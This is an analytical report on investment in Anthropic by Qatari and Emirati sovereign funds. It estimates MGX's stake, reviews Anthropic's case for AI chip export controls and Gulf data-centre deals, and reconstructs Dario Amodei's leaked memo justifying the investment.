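# Gulf State Investment in Anthropic and the Company's Case Against Authoritarian AI

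## The Gulf funds and what they bought

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should keep advanced AI chips away from authoritarian governments. Since 2025 it has also sold shares to funds that belong to two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). If those funds get no control over the company, does selling them shares still conflict with its argument?

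On 20 July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal Slack message ("the memo" from here on) that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Accounts of the Gulf investment usually begin there, but an Abu Dhabi state company had agreed to buy a large block of Anthropic shares sixteen months earlier. That block matters for any estimate of the UAE's stake today. Parts of the record on who the investors are, whom they answer to, when they bought and how much they hold are less settled than press coverage suggests.

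### The funds and the states behind them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose managers answer to the state's rulers or government. Gulf states built theirs from oil and gas revenue so that they would still have an income once the wells ran down. These funds buy shares, property and stakes in private companies for a return, as other large investors do, but their managers ultimately answer to a ruling family. By contrast, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which also put money into Anthropic, invests for the benefit of Canadian teachers.

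Qatar is a hereditary emirate with no political parties, and its emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appoints the government. In 2021, Qataris elected two thirds of the Shura Council, a legislature with limited powers, for the only time. A 2024 referendum ended those elections. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), manages more than $580 billion, according to Darasha, writing for the business news site Zawya. Its chairman in 2025 was Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al Thani, who also ran the central bank.

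The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The rulers choose one of themselves as president, by convention the ruler of Abu Dhabi, which has most of the oil. The current president is Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The Federal National Council is an advisory body. The rulers appoint half its members, and an electorate they select chooses the other half. This report uses "authoritarian" to mean that voters cannot remove the people who govern, which is true of both countries.

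Mubadala is an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, chaired since 2023 by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company that builds large data centres in the UAE. Its chairman is another brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs MGX, the emirate's AI investment company. An Abu Dhabi government council on AI established MGX in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s board meeting* (2025) by WAM, the state news agency. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, who heads G42, attended the board meeting that WAM described.

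So MGX is very closely tied to the Emirati state, more closely than the term "investment firm" suggests. But it also manages other people's money. Gulf News reports that MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments from investors around the world, so some of the profit on its holdings may belong to them. MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI.

### Chips, clusters and export controls

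Anthropic defends export controls on AI chips. These chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, which is most of the computation in training or running a model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. To build a frontier model, a developer links many thousands of these chips into a training cluster, in one data centre or several, so that they work on a single job. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers. Because the best chips are American designs, Washington can require a licence for sales to much of the world, and so can influence who builds large clusters and where. The Gulf states have capital and cheap energy but no comparable chip industry. G42's planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, a joint project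 with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank, would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and it depends on American licences.

### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

Gulf money first came up at Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had bought Anthropic shares for $500 million in 2021. FTX collapsed the following year, leaving its administrators with about 8 per cent of Anthropic, whose value was rising fast. They looked for buyers in early 2024. On 22 March CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors. One source said executives had cited national security, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site that relayed CNBC's report.

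Despite this refusal, Anthropic had no plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, and Mubadala was already considering a purchase, according to CryptoRank's summary of CNBC's reporting. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had the right to object to buyers but were not taking part in the talks, according to the same summary.

A court filing in the bankruptcy case then identified the buyers. FTX agreed to sell most of its stake for $884 million to about two dozen institutions. The largest was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which Mubadala wholly owns. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) reports that ATIC was allotted 16,664,167 shares, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* puts the price at nearly $500 million. That works out at $30 a share and more than half of the shares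 FTX was selling. At Anthropic's $18.4 billion valuation at the time, ATIC's block came to about 2.7 per cent of the company. BTW Media noted that the deal still needed approval from John Dorsey, the Delaware judge in charge of the bankruptcy, so that month's reports describe an agreement rather than a completed purchase.

Some later accounts overstate who was excluded. According to the headline of FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*, Emirati buyers were blocked too, but the article names Mubadala as a possible purchaser. Semafor wrote in 2026 that Anthropic "initially ruled out taking the region's money" and then backtracked. That is too broad for 2024, when the reported refusal covered only Saudi Arabia.

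FTX's sale was a secondary sale, in which one shareholder sells existing shares to another, so the $884 million went to the bankrupt estate and none of it to Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic itself began to issue new shares to Gulf funds and spend the proceeds. This distinction helps Anthropic somewhat, but it does less to support the claim that Gulf ownership was new, because Anthropic had a way to object to an Emirati buyer in 2024 and, according to these reports, did not intend to use it.

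### The funding rounds and the IPO

Private companies raise money in rounds named by letter. Investors in a round buy new shares at an agreed price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones, is the "post-money" valuation that appears in headlines.

QIA invested first. When Anthropic announced its Series F in September 2025, about six weeks after the memo, it listed QIA among the significant investors in the $13 billion round, which valued the company at $183 billion. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and in code generation.

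MGX followed on 12 February 2026 with a more prominent role. Anthropic (2026) named it as one of five co-leads of the $30 billion Series G, under the two lead investors, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue. QIA also invested again. The round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, double its valuation five months earlier. The $65 billion Series H of 28 May raised the valuation to $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed MGX but not QIA among that round's significant investors. Darasha reports that QIA also took part, which is compatible with the company's list because the list does not claim to be complete. Still, the evidence that QIA invested is thinner for Series H than for the earlier rounds. MGX publicised its own investment. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) quotes a social media post in which the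 firm welcomed Anthropic's spending on safety research and computing capacity. The newspaper, which is based in Abu Dhabi, also noted that Anthropic had defended strict chip export rules the year before.

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, on 26 October 2026. On 18 November it set a price of $83 a share, above its marketed range of $70 to $78. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing holders. A separate placement, whose buyers included chip and cloud companies, raised another $26 billion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*. MGX bought more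 stock in the offering.

| Date | Fund | Transaction | Total size | Valuation | What is known of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (agreement) | ATIC, owned by Mubadala | FTX's sale of existing shares | $884 million | $18.4 billion | 16,664,167 shares for nearly $500 million |
| September 2025 | QIA | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | Significant investor; amount not announced |
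| February 2026 | MGX | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | Co-lead; earlier talks over "hundreds of millions" of dollars |
| February 2026 | QIA | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | Significant investor; amount not announced |
| May 2026 | MGX | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Significant investor; amount not announced |
| May 2026 | QIA | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Reported by Darasha, absent from Anthropic's list |
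| November 2026 | MGX | IPO at $83 | $81.3 billion | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with employee shares and options | Added to its holding; amount not announced |

### Did MGX own shares before February 2026?

Sources disagree on whether MGX invested in Anthropic before the Series G. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, wrote after that round that QIA had until then been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer. The National's November 2026 account of MGX's purchases included the Series G but nothing earlier. Anthropic did not list MGX among the Series F investors. WAM's report on a September 2025 meeting where MGX's board reviewed its large investments mentioned OpenAI, the chip company Altera and the software company Databricks, but not Anthropic.

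Gulf News, however, states that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round. Two days before that round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited anonymous sources who expected MGX to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars", and described this as adding to an existing commitment.

EnterpriseAM's account is the weakest of these because it omits the ATIC agreement. That agreement also suggests how the other accounts could be consistent with each other. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, and ATIC agreed to buy its block in the same month that Abu Dhabi set up MGX. If Mubadala later moved the block to MGX, or if the two count it as a joint position, then MGX "already held a stake" without having joined an Anthropic round. No report confirms such a transfer, but the size of MGX's profit is some support for this explanation.

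### How large is MGX's stake?

MGX has not published its holding. A spokesperson did give Bloomberg and The National one figure: at the first day's close of $97.17, the stake carried an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. An unrealised gain is the market value of shares minus what the owner paid for them. If MGX holds *N* shares and paid an average of *p* dollars for each, then

*N* × (97.17 − *p*) = $20 billion.

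Any assumption about *p* therefore gives both the number of shares and their cost.

Finding plausible values of *p* requires putting the share prices on the same scale. The *Anthropic stock* page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the main price per share as $140.97 in the Series F, $259.14 in the Series G and $589.01 in the Series H. Reports on the IPO give the Series H price as $58.90, which implies that Anthropic split each share into ten beforehand. Adjusted for that split, the Series F price was $14.10, the Series G price was $25.91, and the price that ATIC agreed with FTX was $3.00.

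Share prices measure an investor's return better than valuations do, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares, which diluted the existing ones. Between the Series G and the first close, the company's valuation rose by a factor of 4.6, from $380 billion to roughly $1.76 trillion, counting employee shares and options. The share price rose from $25.91 to $97.17, so shares bought in the Series G were worth 3.75 times their purchase price.

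Converting a number of shares into a percentage also requires the total number of shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost of a market commentary and so a weak source, gives about 13.20 billion shares outstanding after the offering. Employee options, unvested stock and shares set aside for future grants add 4.89 billion, for a fully diluted total of 18.09 billion. The valuations of about $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion in HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* imply nearly the same totals, so the count is probably sound.

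The next table takes each entry price in turn and supposes that MGX paid it for every share it owns.

| Average price paid | Shares held | Total cost | Share of stock outstanding | Share of fully diluted stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (FTX sale) | 212 million | $0.6 billion | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| $14.10 (Series F) | 241 million | $3.4 billion | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| $25.91 (Series G) | 281 million | $7.3 billion | 2.1% | 1.6% |
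| $58.90 (Series H) | 523 million | $30.8 billion | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The bottom row can be set aside because it would require MGX to have supplied nearly half of a $65 billion round that it neither led nor co-led. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of that round.

The Series G row also looks doubtful. It shows the smallest investment that could have produced a $20 billion gain without shares bought before 2026. That investment is $7.3 billion, about a quarter of the round, whereas GIC, which led the round, has put a little over $4.5 billion into Anthropic across three rounds. If MGX instead invested $900 million in the Series G, at the top end of "hundreds of millions", that purchase would have gained about $2.5 billion by the first close. The other $17.5 billion would have had to come from later, more expensive shares, costing about $27 billion.

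The ATIC block is about 167 million shares after the split. It cost $0.5 billion and was worth $16.2 billion at the close, a gain of $15.7 billion. That leaves $4.3 billion of the total gain for the shares MGX bought in 2026. If MGX bought all of those later shares at the Series G price, its total cost was about $2.1 billion and it holds some 227 million shares. If it bought them all at the Series H price, the cost was about $7.1 billion and it holds some 279 million shares. Purchases in the IPO raise these figures only slightly, since $1 billion spent at $83 a share buys 12 million shares, less than 0.1% of the company.

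On these assumptions, the best estimate is that MGX holds 1.7 to 2.1 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding stock, or 1.3 to 1.5 per cent fully diluted. The stake would have cost $2 billion to $7 billion and been worth $22 billion to $27 billion at the first close. The percentage is much more certain than the cost. Apart from the Series H, every price MGX could have paid in a private round was far below $97.17, so even a large error in *p* changes the number of shares only slightly, but it can multiply the cost several times over. All these estimates depend on the spokesperson's rounded figure of "about $20 billion", and they would be wrong if that figure included holdings of other Abu Dhabi entities.

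It is unproven that MGX owned shares before February 2026, because nobody has documented how it got them. But the reported gain is very hard to reach without a large block bought early at a low price, and only one recorded purchase of that kind had an Abu Dhabi buyer.

GIC's stake provides a rough check on this method. It was worth about $15 billion at the IPO price, which implies about 180 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of the stock outstanding and 1.0 per cent fully diluted. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) puts GIC's stake at about 1 per cent, so the method gives sensible answers. The same method puts GIC's gain at the first close at about $13 billion, well below MGX's, which fits the MGX spokesperson's claim that the firm is one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors.

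MGX's stake is still a small part of the company. By comparison, Amazon and Google were due to own 14.7 and 13.7 per cent after the offering, though mostly in shares without ordinary votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The gain also depends on the share price. On the second day of trading, the stock fell to about $88.9, which cut the value of a holding the size of MGX's by roughly $2 billion.

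There is no reported gain from which to estimate QIA's stake, but share prices limit the possibilities. To own 1 per cent of the outstanding stock, or 132 million shares, QIA would have needed to spend about $1.9 billion in the Series F, a seventh of that round, or $3.4 billion at the Series G price. The announcements list QIA alphabetically among 19 names for the Series F and 30 for the Series G, and nothing in them suggests it spent that much. The National also counts the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another state investor, among Anthropic's major backers, but gives no figure. The Gulf states together therefore own more than MGX's roughly 2 per cent, but a total above 4 per cent would require investments that no one has reported.

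## Why Anthropic argued for chip controls in China and the Gulf

In the nine months before the memo, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for keeping advanced AI chips away from authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote two essays, and the company sent two submissions to the US government. These documents are mostly about China. They mention the Gulf mainly in warnings about cheap energy, and the measures Anthropic asked Washington to take on the region were much weaker than a ban.

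### From chips to military power and repression

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to believe that AI would by itself favour democracy or peace. He expected it to improve surveillance and propaganda, two of autocrats' main tools. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

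This plan assumes that chips make training clusters possible, that those clusters produce frontier models (the most capable of their day), and that frontier models give governments military power abroad and control at home. Anthropic offered much better evidence for the first of these claims than for the last.

China makes its own AI chips, so American controls limit its clusters only if Chinese chips are worse or scarcer. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed with the Commerce Department on 29 April, gives figures for both. Huawei's newest chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, could perform 1.04 trillion calculations a second per watt, half the 2.08 trillion of Nvidia's GB200. Only about a fifth of the chips produced for an earlier Ascend model were free of defects. Scarcity is the better argument because Anthropic conceded that Huawei's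 complete systems could match or beat Nvidia's on paper while using much more power, and a country with enough power stations can supply that power.

Anthropic also claimed that by 2027 countries using older chips could pay ten times as much to train AI models as countries using current ones. The size of the gap depends on how old the chips are. Anthropic says the power of AI chips has doubled about every two years, and at that pace a tenfold gap takes between six and seven years to open. A country limited to chips from 2020 would therefore be behind by about a factor of ten in 2027, but one with chips from early 2025 would be behind by a factor of about two.

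The link from clusters to models rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer increases its size, its training data and the computation spent on training. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, illustrated this with invented numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40 per cent, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60 per cent. If *C* is the training budget in millions of dollars, then

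share of tasks solved = 20% + 20% × log₁₀(*C*).

If a new method doubles efficiency, 2*C* replaces *C* in the formula, and a developer can reach 40 per cent for $5 million. Amodei argued that developers respond by spending the same money or more to train a better model. In this example, if two developers know the same methods, the one with ten times the computing power therefore stays 20 points ahead, however efficient the methods become.

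Amodei was answering people who thought DeepSeek had made chip controls pointless. The Chinese company had just released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and it put the cost of training one of them at about $6 million. He replied that the model matched American models seven to ten months older, and that training costs were already falling by a factor of about four each year, so a cheap model was to be expected. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the main American companies had.

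If that guess was right, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence either way, because the controls had not yet opened a large gap in chips. The figures Anthropic took from the research group Epoch AI are more useful. They show that since late 2021, American developers had increased their training computation about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold, so the gap was widening by two thirds annually. Yet the American lead in models was shorter than many in the industry had assumed. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that executives at two leading American AI companies said an open Chinese model from Alibaba had made them drastically rethink how far ahead they were.

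Anthropic had much less evidence that frontier models would lead to military power. Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China had millions of chips by then, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China could take the lead by directing more talent and money to military uses and drawing on its larger industrial base. If China did not have the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

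These are forecasts from a man whose company would benefit from the policy, though that does not make them wrong. The closest thing to test evidence in the submissions is about biological weapons, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps than earlier models had. Anthropic noted in a footnote that the model still made critical errors and could give only limited help. This kind of result shows that models were becoming dangerous in one field, but not that the country with the best model would win a war.

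On domestic repression, Amodei relied on the general point about surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic later explained more fully that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI may remove that need. The argument is plausible, but it supports a different policy from the military argument. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages needs only a fairly good model and enough chips to run it on a whole population. A democratic lead in frontier AI would not prevent that, though limits on the number of chips might make it harder.

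### China, the Gulf and authoritarian governments in general

These texts contain three claims that are easy to confuse: that China should not get advanced chips, that developers should not put large clusters in the Gulf, and that authoritarian governments in general should not set the terms on which AI is introduced. A reader can accept any of them and reject the others.

Anthropic made its case on China openly and repeatedly. Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He wrote in a footnote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China "or any other authoritarian country" the benefits of AI in science and medicine. In its March submission on the US AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to ban sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that the existing controls didn't cover. The government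 restricted the chip the following month.

The claim about authoritarian governments in general comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay, Amodei proposes a coalition that would share AI with countries that support its promotion of democracy, a condition that a hereditary ruler could hardly meet at home. The essay leaves unclear whether this arrangement could include authoritarian states that are not adversaries of the United States, such as the UAE and Qatar, which host American forces. Selling shares to Gulf funds bears on this claim more directly than on the other two, because it neither sends chips to China nor builds data centres in Abu Dhabi.

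Anthropic was least explicit about Gulf clusters. In March, it projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it urged the government to add 50 gigawatts for AI. It warned that companies might go abroad if America failed to build this capacity, and that some authoritarian regimes were "already actively courting American AI companies" with cheap and abundant energy. It named no country, but its footnote cited two articles about data centres in the Middle East.

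By April, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis to the risk of dependence on other countries. It compared AI data centres with solar panels and lithium batteries, which American inventors developed and Chinese firms came to dominate, and warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centres to run its AI and perhaps to train it. This argument would count against a large cluster in Norway as well as one in the UAE, although dependence is worse when the host country is hostile or unreliable.

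### What Anthropic asked of the Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and companies were to comply from 15 May. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Tier 1 covered close allies, which could buy chips with few restrictions. Most of the world fell into Tier 2, where limits applied, and adversaries such as China were in Tier 3, under strict controls.

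*American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, places the UAE in Tier 2. Qatar and Saudi Arabia were also in Tier 2, since neither was among the 18 allies in Tier 1 or under the American arms embargo that put a country in Tier 3. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the Tier 2 caps as an admission of the limits of enforcement. American officials could not watch every data centre in the world, so they tried to reduce the number of spare chips abroad that might reach China.

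Anthropic strongly supported the rule and asked the government not to pause it. It also asked for changes to Tier 2, some stricter and one more generous. Under the rule, a buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence, and the order would not count toward the country's cap. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could place many orders just below it. It also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls.

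The generous change concerned agreements between governments. In March, Anthropic presented these purely as a restriction. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It would promise to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April, Anthropic kept these terms but presented the agreements as a way for well-secured Tier 2 countries to move up a tier or get more chips. It also said signatories would have to address Chinese customers' remote use of chips.

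Three months before the memo, Anthropic's official position therefore allowed very large data centres in the Gulf if the host governments accepted American terms. Anthropic still wanted most of the construction to happen in the United States, and it endorsed the rule's requirements to that effect. But its requests would not have barred the UAE from hosting more than 50,000 chips, and the April version gave the country a reason to sign.

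### Why the location of a cluster matters

Anthropic warned that training models or storing model weights in authoritarian countries would expose American developers to theft, disruption and coercion. A government can cut off the electricity to any building on its territory, send in police or change the law. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the finished model without paying for the training. A country that stole them could skip training, which chip controls are meant to block.

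A Gulf government is more likely to threaten to shut down a cluster than to seize it openly, because seizure would be a drastic act and the chips would lose much of their value without American software, spare parts and replacements. If American companies relied on Gulf data centres to serve their customers, the government could ask for concessions in return for keeping them running. The United States would also have leverage, because the host would want new chips every few years. The balance would depend on how much of America's computing was in the Gulf, so Anthropic's forecast of dependence matters more to this argument than the security of any one site.

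CSIS points out that customers can use AI chips remotely, so a Chinese company could train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi without moving any hardware. Inspectors would not detect this kind of diversion by counting the chips. The data centre's operator therefore has to know who its customers really are, which makes G42's record important.

American national security officials have criticised G42 for years over its portfolio companies' links to Chinese military and intelligence firms and the personal affiliations of its chief executive, Peng Xiao. In a staff report, Senate Banking Democrats list Huawei and the genetics company BGI among the partners he cultivated. They also repeat the gravest allegation, that technology from G42 helped China improve its missiles, which the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 and attributed to US intelligence. The staff report is partisan, written to show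 that the Trump administration favoured the UAE after an Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and the intelligence behind the missile claim is not public.

G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-linked Emirati firm that dissolved after a scandal in 2019. DarkMatter had taken part in years of covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists, according to a *Wired* investigation that CSIS summarises. This is more concrete evidence for the argument about domestic repression than anything in Anthropic's own texts, and it involves a state that now has a stake in Anthropic.

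G42 responds that it chose the American side. The CSIS researchers toured the UAE in late 2024 on a visit that the Emirati embassy helped arrange. G42 told them it had sold its holdings in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies in November 2023. It also claimed to have scrapped Chinese hardware that cost up to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, told the researchers that its own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. G42 also described strict checks on customers, especially those training frontier models.

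The removal of the hardware is the best supported part of this account, even though Microsoft has an interest in defending its partner. The sale of the shares is less convincing, because Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The decoupling also covered only G42. The state telecoms company e&, which co-owned G42's data centre developer, was still working with Huawei in 2024, and the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang that July. G42 and Microsoft representatives said that security at the data centre the researchers toured matched normal American commercial standards. CSIS found no evidence against this, but noted that G42's controls were hard to assess without much more detail on how the company applied them. It is also unclear whether those standards would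 stop a determined state, at G42's data centres or at American ones.

### The case for selling chips to the Gulf

Anthropic's support for tighter chip controls put it at odds with much of its industry. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted its position with that of Microsoft and Nvidia. To show how inventive smugglers were, Anthropic had cited one who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and others who packed chips with live lobsters. Nvidia gave the sharpest reply. In a statement to CNBC in early May, it called such stories "tall tales" and told American companies to concentrate on innovation.

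Nvidia sells the chips, so its reply is hardly neutral, but Anthropic's examples were poor. The source it cited for the pregnancy bump describes about 200 Intel desktop processors, which are not AI chips. It also cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million, or about $226 each, far below the roughly $23,500 that Anthropic itself gave as the cost of an H100. Its strongest case came from Singapore, where prosecutors alleged fraud over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply DeepSeek. At the H100 price, that sum would buy up to 17,000 chips, which is enough to matter to one company but far below the millions that Amodei thought decisive. He had argued in January that it is possible to hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion.

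A smuggler can't hide a million chips, but a Chinese company could legally rent some of them from a third-country data centre that bought them openly. This is a better argument for Tier 2 caps than smuggling, and Nvidia did not answer it by mocking the claim that chips were smuggled with live lobsters.

Supporters of sales also argue on strategic grounds that every country that wants AI will buy its infrastructure from someone. If it buys American chips and cloud services, its companies write their software for American systems, its engineers train on them, and its government must meet American conditions to get the next generation. If Washington refuses to sell, Huawei will offer an alternative. A Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was already using slow American licensing "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials, and one Emirati official said that his country had to get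 advanced technology from somewhere. Oracle, a partner in G42's planned one-gigawatt cluster, called the Diffusion Rule "incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last* (2025) and warned that it left Chinese competitors free to sell where American companies could not.

The energy shortage strengthens this case. If American developers need tens of gigawatts within a few years, as Anthropic argued, and the United States cannot connect that much power in time, then data centres in the Gulf add to the capacity of American companies. Keeping chips out of the region would not add generating capacity in the United States, and it might leave the American side with fewer working chips.

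Emirati officials could also point to G42, which had given up Chinese equipment and investments. They told the CSIS researchers that American technological leadership was their main reason for decoupling from China. They wanted a clear route to better treatment and resented a Commerce Department classification that grouped the UAE with Yemen and Pakistan. One official said the government hesitated to go further without knowing what it would get in return. Anthropic's April proposal to let countries earn more chips through security agreements was similar to this request.

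The order of events suggests that conditions on chip sales, rather than the sales themselves, deserve the credit for G42's break with China. G42 sold its Chinese holdings in 2023, while Washington was still withholding large shipments, and the US government reportedly approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in late 2024. Once a customer has what it needs, the seller's leverage depends on how hard it would be for the customer to switch. Microsoft executives claimed that American infrastructure would "lock" the UAE in. CSIS was sceptical, partly because Anthropic runs its models with several cloud providers and on different kinds of chip. G42 likewise aims to build its services so that customers need not care whose chips they run on.

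Huawei's weakness can also support either side, depending on how long it lasts. CSIS notes that China can't make enough advanced chips for a large Gulf project. As long as that holds, the Emirati threat to turn to Huawei is not very credible, and the United States can demand strict terms. If China's factories are going to catch up, the case for tying the Gulf to American systems first is much stronger. So the two sides disagree less about the Gulf than about how long the Chinese shortage will last and whether Washington would enforce the conditions it attaches to sales.

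### The withdrawal of the rule and the agreements of May 2025

The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's submission and two days before companies had to comply. President Trump began a tour of the Gulf the same day. In Riyadh, Nvidia and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a plan for several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The announcements in Qatar centred on aircraft and defence.

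The Emirati agreement was the largest. On 14 May, Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Senate Banking Democrats, who rely on that reporting, add that 100,000 of these would go to G42 each year and that the deal provided a roadmap for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Reuters' sources expected American companies to receive the remaining chips. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defended the Gulf deals on strategic grounds, arguing that American technology should become the standard before China's could.

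An estimate of how many chips five gigawatts could power needs a figure for each chip that includes its share of cooling, networking and other equipment. CSIS equates a 30-megawatt data centre with about 15,000 H100s and a 100-megawatt one with 50,000 to 60,000. That makes 1.7 to 2 kilowatts per chip, and so

5,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 2.5 million H100s,

or about 3 million at the lower figure. Newer chips use more power and do more work. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, whereas Anthropic's submission lists the GB200 at 1,200. If the rest of the equipment grows in proportion, the campus could run about 1.5 to 1.75 million chips of the newer type. The import plan points to the same order of magnitude, since 500,000 chips a year for five years would be 2.5 million.

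Measured in H100s, the full campus would have 50 to 60 times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly owned. It would also draw as much power as Anthropic had projected, two months earlier, for training one frontier model in 2027. Amodei had written that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and the United States was now discussing that many for the UAE, a monarchy whose national security adviser chairs G42, the company building the site. The danger depends heavily on who would use the chips. The UAE would gain much less from a campus where American companies ran finished models for customers in the region than from one where G42 trained its own.

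None of this was settled by the time of the memo. In June, Reuters' sources described the campus deal as far from final, and the licences for G42's first large shipment came months later. Washington had not yet written a replacement for the Diffusion Rule either. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to ensure that the new rule kept most of the computing used for frontier training in the United States and set strong security conditions for data centres abroad. Anthropic wanted much the same, and on 23 July, three days after Amodei told his staff about the Gulf money, its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* again called strict export controls crucial to American leadership.

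## The leaked memo's case for taking the money

Three days before Anthropic repeated its call for strict export controls, Dario Amodei sent his staff a Slack message explaining why the company would ask two Gulf monarchies for money. *WIRED* obtained the message and published excerpts in July 2025, but the full text has never come out. The numbered version below reconstructs his argument from the excerpts in *WIRED* and the outlets that quoted it. It may not follow his order, and it may omit his answers to some objections.

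1. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more" of capital, and Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without access to it.
2. It is dangerous to give authoritarian governments the hardware for AI, because they could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial" investment does not give them that.
3. It would have been better if no AI company had built close ties with the region. The attempt to prevent this failed, rivals gained an advantage, and a company that holds back alone falls behind.
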